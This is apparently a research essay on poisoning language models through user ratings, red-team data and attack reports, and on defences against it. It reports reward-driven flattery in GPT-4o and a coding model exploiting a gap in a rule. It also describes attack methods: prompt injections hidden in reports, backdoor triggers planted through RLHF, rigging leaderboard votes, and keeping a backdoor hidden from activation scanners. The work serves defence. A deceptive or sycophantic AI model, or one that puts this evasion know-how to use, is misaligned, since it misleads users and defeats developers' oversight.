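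To determine whether users had poisoned Tay, someone would have to send the same messages to the version Microsoft launched and the version it withdrew. The accounts gathered by MITRE and the incident database include no such comparison, and they don't describe how or how often Tay's weights changed. Tay is therefore good evidence that a crowd will organize to misuse a chatbot within hours, but weak evidence about poisoning. People noticed Tay's failure because it happened in public, whereas a modern assistant answers most users in private.

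### Trolls among BlenderBot's teachers

When Meta opened its research chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022, it required users to agree not to provoke the bot into offensive statements on purpose. Users could give each message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) explains that the company planned to train on this feedback and to filter out or give less weight to anything suspicious.

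The company had already simulated the effect of trolls. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) describes a safety classifier trained on labels from equal numbers of helpers and trolls. It made errors on 31 percent of test examples when the trolls' labels were left in and 8 percent when all of their data was removed, compared with 4 percent when everybody was a helper. The 8 percent is a best case, since a real developer doesn't know in advance who the trolls are.

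The live data turned out to be much less hostile. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analyzed about 228,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5 percent of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of them. They then asked crowdworkers to judge a sample of the bot's messages, with three people voting on each. The table gives the share that the crowdworkers considered good:

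| How the user had rated the bot's message | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked for another reason | 71.1% | 65.9% |

In adversarial conversations, the messages users liked were somewhat better than those they left unrated. Dishonest ratings should have favored worse messages than average, so Xu and colleagues conclude that much of this feedback was genuine. Somebody can insult a chatbot and still rate its answers honestly. These users liked 1.5 percent of messages, compared with 2.6 percent in ordinary conversations.

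The table also shows that honest feedback is noisy. Even in ordinary conversations, crowdworkers approved of 44 percent of the messages that users had marked as inappropriate. A developer that treated every disagreement with trained reviewers as sabotage would throw out a lot of sincere feedback.

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 of these ratings. To remove trolls, they trained models on parts of the data, used them to predict the remaining ratings, and dropped users who disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the reward model's accuracy from 80.7 to 82.0 percent. Training on about 23,000 labels from crowdworkers instead gave 88.8 percent, so better labels improved ordinary accuracy far more than removing suspicious users did. The comparison does not measure how well removal works against a careful attacker, who could rate honestly most of the time and stay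 below the threshold.

Meta retrained the model on this data. People judged 94.4 percent of responses from the retrained version, BlenderBot 3x, to be good, up from 85.3 percent. In tests on a smaller version, training the bot to imitate everything users had typed made it worse. Training directly on users' ratings brought no significant gain, while training on labels from the best reward model brought a large one.

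The team also retrained the bot's safety classifier on conversations from the live service, which makes this an early public example of an attack-report channel. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the classifier's score for detecting unsafe messages from the service rose from 51 to 98. The old classifier scored low partly because it had been screening the service, so the unsafe messages that remained were ones it had missed. Performance didn't suffer on three of four older public datasets, but on the fourth, a set of deliberately difficult messages, the score fell from 86 to 79 after retraining on the new attack data, even without an attacker's involvement. Xu and colleagues nevertheless say that performance on the older datasets didn't suffer.

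BlenderBot 3 shows that a developer can improve a chatbot by learning from the public, even when many of its members are hostile. But Xu and colleagues measured average quality and safety, so a backdoor with a secret trigger would not have affected their results.

### How GPT-4o became a flatterer

OpenAI's sycophancy episode of April 2025 is the best-documented case in which ratings helped make a major commercial model worse, though no attack was involved. OpenAI published accounts of the episode on April 29 and May 2. In the first, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

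In its second account, OpenAI blames the new reward signal from users' ratings, combined with other changes, for weakening the main reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI also notes that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The company hasn't published an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so it is fair to say that the ratings contributed, but not that they were the only cause.

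The update certainly changed the model's weights, and OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop it. Automated tests looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test that specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favorable results over the testers' impressions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

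OpenAI released the update on April 25. By April 27, feedback from users and its own monitoring had led the company to change the model's system prompt as a temporary fix. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The user trial was a poor check because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the training signal. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, training on their ratings produces more flattery, which then looks like an improvement in a trial that measures whether people like the result. An attacker who pushed a model toward something users enjoy could get the change through such a trial for the same reason. However, OpenAI noticed this change within days because it affected conversations on every subject.

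### Praise for answering a jailbreak

Users also give feedback without clicking anything, by thanking a chatbot or complaining to it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such replies in two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for their chat logs. LMSYS-chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models.

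The researchers read through examples and found that users tended to praise a model for answering improper requests it could have refused. In the LMSYS data, many prompts that drew positive feedback were jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model to encourage it to go further. In both collections, prompts that led to praise also scored slightly higher for toxicity than random prompts.

These users deliberately sought harmful answers in their current conversations, but nothing in the study suggests that they were thinking about the next model. If a developer treats the praise in these logs as a reward, it will train the model to comply with jailbreaks, and these users will have poisoned the model by accident.

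The size of the effect is uncertain. Liu and colleagues don't report what share of all praise came from jailbreaks. They found feedback in the logs with a language model that correctly distinguished praise, complaints and neutral messages only 55 percent of the time on fully annotated conversations. The source of the data also matters, since the prompts that earned praise in WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, were of higher quality than average. Refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses in both collections and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so users weren't mainly complaining about being refused.

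### Rigged votes at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and asks which is better. It turns the votes into a public ranking that AI companies use in their marketing, so they and their supporters have a reason to cheat. To cheat, a voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) identified the model more than 95 percent of the time in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. In their offline simulation, roughly a thousand dishonest votes were enough to change the ranking.

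*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that only hundreds of rigged votes could raise a model's ranking. Any one model appears in only about 1 percent of comparisons, so waiting for it to appear wastes most of a cheater's time. But the ranking is calculated from all the votes together, so a vote between two other models can also move the favored one up or down. Min and colleagues therefore chose votes for their effect on the favored model's ranking, even when that model wasn't in the comparison. They tested the method on about 1.7 million past votes.

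Both teams ran simulations, so neither establishes that anyone has rigged the live ranking this way. A rigged vote becomes poisoned preference data only if a developer trains on it, which is possible because the Arena has publicly released some of its votes with the prompts and answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding Arena data to a model's training more than doubled its win rate on a related benchmark. This gives companies a strong reason to use such data, but it doesn't establish that they train on the votes themselves.

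Voting for a model because of who made it would also be an inefficient way to poison training data. Such votes would favor that model's good and bad answers alike, so a model trained on them would mostly learn the favored model's style. To plant a backdoor, the voter would have to choose prompts and answers with a trigger in mind.

### The missing case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an attacker planting a backdoor in a commercial language model through ratings, attack reports or red-team data. Attackers do have a motive, since organized groups already try to influence models through a different channel, text scraped from the web. The pro-Russian Pravda network of websites appears to be one example.

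The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. People noticed the incidents described here because the damage was visible: Tay insulted strangers, Kaspersky's product blocked Steam, and ChatGPT flattered its users. A backdoor would cause no visible damage of this kind. A company that found one would still have to trace it to particular ratings or reports, and might prefer not to publish what it learned.

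The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no attacker has planted such a backdoor. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a major model contains one, and that the public would have heard about it only one time in ten. Hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 18 percent. For a crude attack that made a model visibly worse for everyone, which the public might hear about nine times in ten, hearing nothing would lower the estimate from 20 percent to about 2 percent.

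## Tests of defences

As with the attacks, most of the evidence on defences comes from simulations. A filter doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, but it has to catch a large share of the poison. If an attack needs n poisoned examples in the training set and a filter catches a fraction c of those sent, the attacker has to send

n / (1 − c)

Catching half the poison only doubles the attacker's work, while catching 90 percent multiplies it by ten.

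### Screening reports as they arrive

Huang and colleagues tried two defences against their own attack on rapid response. In one, a separate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, checked each report for a hidden prompt injection before the model that writes variants could read it. They tested this check on 300 ordinary reports and on 18 poisoned reports for each of seven versions of the attack. It missed 10.3 percent of the poisoned reports and wrongly rejected 3.8 percent of the ordinary ones.

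The attack needed 18 reports to fill 1 percent of the training data. To get 18 past this screen, an attacker would have to send about 175 (18 / 0.103), and the screen would reject 157 of them. A developer might notice the extra rejections. With about 880 honest reports, as in the simulation, the screen would normally reject 34, or 4 percent of all reports. The attack would raise that to about 190, or 18 percent. But a developer with 50,000 honest reports would already have 1,900 false alarms, and another 157 would be hard to notice.

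The screen missed 24.1 percent of the reports in the version aimed at programming tasks, so an attacker who chose that version would need to send only about 75 reports. The differences between versions are uncertain because each had only 18 reports. A bigger problem is that the figure of 175 assumes an attacker who sends every report without testing it first. Anyone can use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, so an attacker could test drafts privately and send only the ones that pass. A developer can make this harder by keeping its screening model secret and not telling senders whether it rejected their reports.

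Huang and colleagues also tried cutting the injection out of detected reports and keeping the rest. This removed the entire report in 35 percent of cases and left traces of the injection in 56 percent. Discarding the whole report seems better, since the screen rejects few honest ones.

The other defence was to have Meta SecAlign write the variants instead of Gemini. Meta SecAlign is a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to ignore instructions planted in the text it processes. Using it cut the share of law questions blocked from 98 percent to zero.

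This is the best result in the study, but it covers only the attack on law questions, not the backdoor that lets harmful requests through. The comparison also switched from Gemini to Llama with no run on an ordinary Llama model, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the special training. Most importantly, the attack was fixed and handwritten. Huang and colleagues cite several attacks that adapt to their target and defeat SecAlign, and they expect automated search to find an injection that works on any model. A developer could use both defences together, so that an injection would have to work on two models at once, but Huang and colleagues didn't test this.

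### Limits on who can send what

Other defences, such as per-account limits and reputation scores, are based on the sender instead of the text. Huang and colleagues didn't test either. The nearest evidence discussed here comes from Meta's BlenderBot 3, where dropping users who often disagreed with the reward model's predictions made the reward model slightly more accurate. Those users were ordinary trolls, and nobody was trying to plant a backdoor.

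A limit of five reports per account would force an attacker to open 35 accounts to send 175 reports, but only four to send 18. The limit therefore works best alongside a screen that the attacker can't test reports against beforehand. Its cost to the attacker depends on the price of an account, which a developer can raise by requiring a payment card or a verified phone number.

With a reputation system, the developer gives more weight to people whose earlier reports proved useful. An attacker can get around this by sending honest reports for a few months first, but that takes work and tells the developer about some real vulnerabilities. The system may also delay useful reports, because the first person to report a new jailbreak may well be a newcomer, and making newcomers wait would slow down a system meant to be fast.

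Rando and Tramèr suggested, but didn't test, having different people write the prompts and rate the answers. This defence looks more promising. Suppose dishonest workers make up 5 percent of a red team and put a trigger in every prompt they write, giving about 2,100 triggered comparisons in a dataset the size of Anthropic's. If they also rate the answers, all 2,100 labels are false. If the developer gives each prompt to a random worker for rating, only about 105 are false, and the nearly 2,000 honest labels train the reward model to ignore the trigger. The developer has to pay a second worker, however, and the separation is hard to apply to chatbot ratings, where the developer wants the opinion of the person who asked the question.

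### Filtering a finished dataset

A developer can also search the whole dataset for anomalies before training on it. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues), a study from the research programme LASR Labs, tested such filters against an insider who secretly wants a model to favour turkeys (the animal) or the United Kingdom. To make the test realistic, the training also had the legitimate purpose of shortening the model's answers.

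The researchers attacked Gemma-3-12B in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on short answers written by a copy of itself that was instructed to love the target. They had removed every explicit reference to the target, so any influence had to come through subtler patterns in the text. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader gave a point for praising the target and subtracted one for criticising it, and some prompts encouraged the model to mention the target.

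The word-frequency filter looked for words that were unusually common compared with a trusted dataset. The meaning filter looked for examples that resembled each other more than they resembled trusted ones. A language model, GPT-5-mini, also read the dataset for suspicious themes. As a control, the researchers removed 10 percent of examples at random. The table gives the share of poisoned examples that each method removed:

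| Method | Turkeys, graded | UK, graded, handmade prompts | UK, graded, existing prompts | Turkeys, supervised | UK, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 7% | 7% | 8% | 10% | 10% |
| Language model | 19% | 7% | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| Word frequency | 32% | 11% | 6% | 2% | 6% |
| Meaning | 68% | 6% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

In the best result, a filter removed 68 percent of the poison, so an attacker would have to send about three times as much. Most of the other results were close to those of random removal. The filters did better on turkeys than on the United Kingdom, probably because turkeys are rarer in ordinary training data. Training on the filtered data weakened the graded attacks on behalf of the UK, but random removal weakened them about as much. Draganov and colleagues conclude that neither attackers nor defenders clearly win.

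A test more relevant to red-team data applied the filters to a clean dataset of harmful prompts of the kind developers use to teach refusals. The word-frequency filter flagged 77.6 percent of this dataset when set to flag 10 percent of ordinary clean data, and 11.2 percent when set to flag 5 percent. Attack data looks unusual next to ordinary conversations even when submitted honestly, so the trusted comparison set has to consist of attack data too.

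These attacks differ from hostile feedback in that the insider poisoned between 25 and 100 percent of the data and used no trigger. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, also fell by 10 to 15 points, which might alert a developer. A counting filter would probably do better against a fixed trigger word.

### Training that tolerates false labels

If some false labels get through, the training method can try to limit their influence. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed versions of DPO designed for an attacker who deliberately reverses labels. They don't try to work out which labels are false. They calculate how much damage each comparison could do if its label were reversed:

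s = β · ‖ ψ(x, A) − ψ(x, B) ‖

Here ψ is a list of numerical features of a prompt and an answer, so s is large when the two answers are very different. The score s doesn't depend on which answer the label favours, so an attacker can't lower it by reversing the label. Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores, while Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight.

Yang and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the dataset has N comparisons and the attacker reverses at most K of them, the average pull of training after trimming differs from the pull of the full clean dataset by at most

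B + K · s′ / (N − K)

where s′ is the highest score left and B is the error from deleting honest comparisons. The fraction K / (N − K) is about 0.01 when K is 1 percent of the data and 0.43 when it is 30 percent. The guarantee requires the developer to set K at or above the true number of reversed labels. It also covers only models whose preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features, which excludes ordinary language models.

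The main experiment used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers and a simple model of this kind. The attacker reversed 30 percent of the labels, which Yang and colleagues call a severe stress test. They measured how much each trained model's choices differed from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. The "penalty" in the table discourages the model from moving away from its starting point.

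| Method | No attack | Random labels reversed | Highest-scoring labels reversed | Labels chosen to reach a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

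Trim-K works very well when the attacker reverses exactly the labels that Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack, it deleted only 42 percent of the reversed labels and did worse than no defence. The penalty worked much better, and adding trimming to it helped a little more. WDPO, an older method designed for data whose source changes over time, did best against the targeted attack, but it changed the model nearly as much when there was no attack.

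The result for rDPO helps explain why it hardly protected Llama 2 in Fu and colleagues' experiments. If e is the share of labels assumed to be wrong, rDPO replaces the usual loss with

( (1 − e) · loss(label as given) − e · loss(label reversed) ) / (1 − 2e)

rDPO cancels random labelling mistakes on average, but it does so by giving every label more weight. When e, the assumed rate of flipped labels, is 0.3 and the model has no preference yet, each label's gradient is two and a half times as large as in ordinary DPO. If an attacker has chosen false labels that push the model in the same direction, rDPO amplifies their effect.

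The defences look worse against smaller attacks, which are more realistic. On 6,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data with 5 percent of labels reversed, ordinary DPO ended up 0.015 from the clean model on a similar measure, and Trim-K with the penalty ended up 0.039 away. At 10 percent the figures were 0.034 and 0.048. Only at 20 percent did the defence end up closer to the clean model than ordinary DPO. A developer also doesn't know the right value of K. The "no attack" figures for Trim-K in the table assume the developer correctly sets K to zero. Setting it to 30 percent on clean data moved the model by 0.018.

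Yang and colleagues didn't test a backdoor, and I don't expect their guarantee to help much against one. It limits the average change across the dataset, whereas a backdoor needs a large change on a few prompts, which hardly affects the average. Another weakness of checking one stage at a time is that weak poison at separate stages can combine, as Sanderson and colleagues found.

### Doing without outsiders' data

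A developer can avoid hostile reports by generating its own attacks, as OpenAI does for its Atlas browser agent, so that no outsider writes the training text. The developer then learns only about attacks its own system can generate, although OpenAI's system also imitates outside techniques. Alternatively, a staff member could describe a reported jailbreak in their own words and give only that description to the model that writes variants. This would keep the reporter's text away from that model, but every report would take some staff time.

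When an AI grader replaces human raters, the risk comes from whoever controls the grader. In their reinforcement-learning attack, Draganov and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the prompts and had the grader secretly reward praise for the target. The model then chose the target in more than 40 percent of comparisons with an alternative, up from about 20 percent, while its answers still became shorter as intended. An outside user without access to the grader couldn't do this, but an employee who can edit its instructions could.

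For tasks such as mathematics and coding, an automatic check can replace the grader, so a false thumbs-up has no effect. But developers collect ratings for judgements that cannot be reduced to a simple rule, such as whether an answer is tactful or a refusal was justified. Attackers can also still plant a trigger in training that uses automatic checks, as *Backdoors in RLVR* reports, and a model may exploit a gap in a rule, as Cursor's coding model did.

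### Searching a trained model for a trigger

Ordinary benchmarks are almost useless for finding a backdoor, so the developer has to look for the trigger itself. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger by chance, a benchmark with 10,000 prompts has about a 1 percent chance of including it once, and that one answer would change the score by 0.01 percentage points.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition to find backdoors in five Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters each. The organisers used RLHF to plant a different universal jailbreak backdoor in each model. For each model, participants had to find a short string that made its answers to any harmful request as harmful as possible. An unpoisoned reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average score, summed over the five models, was 12.0 without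 any trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers.

Twelve teams sent valid entries. A team from EPFL, a Swiss university, won with a score of −33.4. Krystof Mitka of the University of Twente came second with −29.7, and the third-placed team scored −20.4. Four teams did about as well as random strings, or worse.

Both leading entries compared the five models with each other. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and training changes the embeddings of the tokens in the training data. The tokens in a trigger appeared unusually often in one model's training data and not in the others', so their embeddings should differ most between models. For four of the models, the EPFL team used this to cut 32,001 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. A shortlist of 50 tokens reduces the number of possible five-token triggers from about 3 × 10²² to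 about 300 million. The team then searched by changing one token at a time and keeping any change that made the model's answers more harmful.

Mitka recovered one trigger exactly and another except for its last character. For one model, the EPFL team found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger and produced more harmful answers than the trigger did, so a defender doesn't have to find the attacker's exact words. The third-placed team searched for strings that made harmful answers more probable, without comparing the models. It used example answers from a model that Rando and Tramèr had already poisoned, and it failed on one of the five models.

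These teams knew far more than a developer would. They knew that every model had a backdoor, what the backdoor did, and that its trigger was 5 to 15 tokens long. A month before the deadline, the organisers added that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. Mitka used this to complete a trigger from fragments of words. The teams also had an unpoisoned reward model and five closely related models with different triggers. A developer has earlier versions of its own model, but comparing a new version with an old one would reveal every token that retraining affected, not just those in a trigger.

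The poisoning rate was 25 percent, five times the rate Rando and Tramèr had needed. Rando and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would find a backdoor planted with less poisoned data.

### Newer scanners

Recent scanners are designed to work without sibling models or hints. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that requires no assumptions about the trigger or what it does. The Hacker News (2026) lists the three signs it relies on. When a trigger is present, the model focuses on it in isolation and its output becomes much less random. Backdoored models also tend to reveal memorised pieces of the poisoned data, and approximate versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor. According to TechRadar's *As adoption grows confidence in safeguards must rise with it*, the scanner gets the model to output memorised text, picks out suspicious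 strings and ranks them as possible triggers.

This fits the evidence from the competition that other strings can set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger can produce harmful answers. But the method depends on the model having memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the idea on a model they had poisoned themselves and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*). An assistant backdoored through ratings might memorise even less, because PPO trains it on its own answers and not on the text of the poisoned ones.

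Their own scanner starts with a public model that the defender believes is clean. They train it to imitate the suspect model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its response to a trigger, which those prompts don't contain. They then measure the gap between the two models on new prompts:

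gap(x) = sum over layers of ‖ imitation's activations on x − suspect's activations on x ‖

A large gap suggests that the suspect model is doing something unusual. On all eight backdoored models tested, prompts with the trigger stood out by between 7 and 205 standard deviations on a variant of this measure. A defender doesn't have those prompts, so it matters whether related prompts stand out too. One backdoor responded to prompts gushing about a particular book series. Prompts that merely mentioned the books were about six standard deviations above normal, and prompts gushing about another fictional series were nearly three above. An auditor could work out the trigger's theme from these related prompts.

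Two of the eight models, both from the 2024 competition, show the limits of the approach because their triggers are arbitrary strings with no related topics to test. The scanner did flag harmful requests as a sensitive area, but two models with different safety training will also disagree on those requests. Haselhorst and colleagues say they don't expect the scanner to find an arbitrary memorised trigger, the kind Rando and Tramèr planted. Haselhorst and colleagues also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

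Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to hide the signal by training the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. At the strongest setting, prompts about the books fell from 1st to 86th place among 518 groups, but the backdoor worked on only 13 percent of triggered prompts. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without giving up the behaviour. That seems too strong, because at a milder setting the backdoor still worked 48 percent of the time and the prompts about the books dropped to 31st place. An attacker who can try again may settle for that. But an outsider who sends ratings or reports couldn't use this method, because it requires control over how the model is trained.

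An outsider can still choose a trigger that is hard to search for. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors triggered by several short strings spread across a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model. A scanner that tests one prompt at a time would probably miss both kinds.

A defender who can detect a trigger inside a model may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but many features that detect a trigger don't control the response. Turning off certain other features did suppress the language switch.

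### Trusted tests, records and rollback

A developer can write a set of test questions that no outsider can influence and use it to compare each new version of a model with the last. In Huang and colleagues' simulation, training continued until the classifier scored at least 90 percent on held-out reports, but some of those reports were poisoned too, so a high score was weak evidence that the classifier worked properly. On a trusted set with 20 questions on each of 50 subjects, the poisoned classifier would have blocked nearly all 20 law questions, while a clean one would have blocked almost none. The developer would have to check each subject separately, because the overall blocking rate would rise by only 2 percentage points.

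An attacker can get around trusted questions by picking a subject that the developer is unlikely to test. Kaspersky's experience with altered copies of legitimate programs illustrates this risk, because the trouble began only when new versions of those programs came out. Trusted questions also don't protect against a secret trigger.

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research agenda, proposes keeping tamper-proof records of all the data that goes into a model. It focuses mainly on insiders and powerful groups who might give an advanced AI a secret loyalty. Such records would stop an insider from secretly adding data, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest rating, which would be recorded accurately. For feedback channels, records are mainly useful after an attack. Once a developer finds a hostile report, it can look up everything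 else from the same account and see which model versions were trained on it. This only works if the developer hasn't removed the link between each person's contributions to protect privacy.

Restoring an earlier version is quick when the fault is recent and obvious, as it was with the sycophantic GPT-4o. With a backdoor, the developer first has to work out when the poisoned data arrived. If a model gets a new version every five hours, as Cursor's Composer did, a backdoor that goes unnoticed for ten days could be in 48 versions. Restoring the last clean version would also discard what the model learned from honest feedback during those ten days. The experiments discussed here don't test how well a developer could recover from this.

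### Attackers who get a second try

Most of these tests give the attacker little or no chance to adapt to the defence. Huang and colleagues used fixed injections, and Haselhorst and colleagues let the attacker respond with only one of their backdoors. Draganov and colleagues did try prompts from an existing dataset, expecting them to be harder to filter than handmade ones, but the handmade prompts remained more effective after filtering.

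Forethought proposes a longer contest in which the defenders choose their best filters and audits and leave them unchanged while the attackers look for a way through. If the attackers succeed, they keep their method fixed while the defenders improve theirs. If the defenders can't recover, the researchers give them something extra, such as data records or the right to keep their filter secret, and test whether that is enough. The results would help companies judge which security measures are worth paying for. Forethought suspects that frontier companies currently audit their finished models but don't keep complete tamper-proof records or reliably prevent someone from swapping in a different model.

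One open question is whether a developer can remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The developer might plant ten triggers of its own, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it learns to ignore the unknown one as well. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) pursues a closely related idea, in which the defender plants a backdoor and uses it to remove an unknown one. This relies on the two backdoors sharing some internal mechanisms. An attacker would presumably respond by looking for a backdoor that works differently from any the defender is likely to plant.
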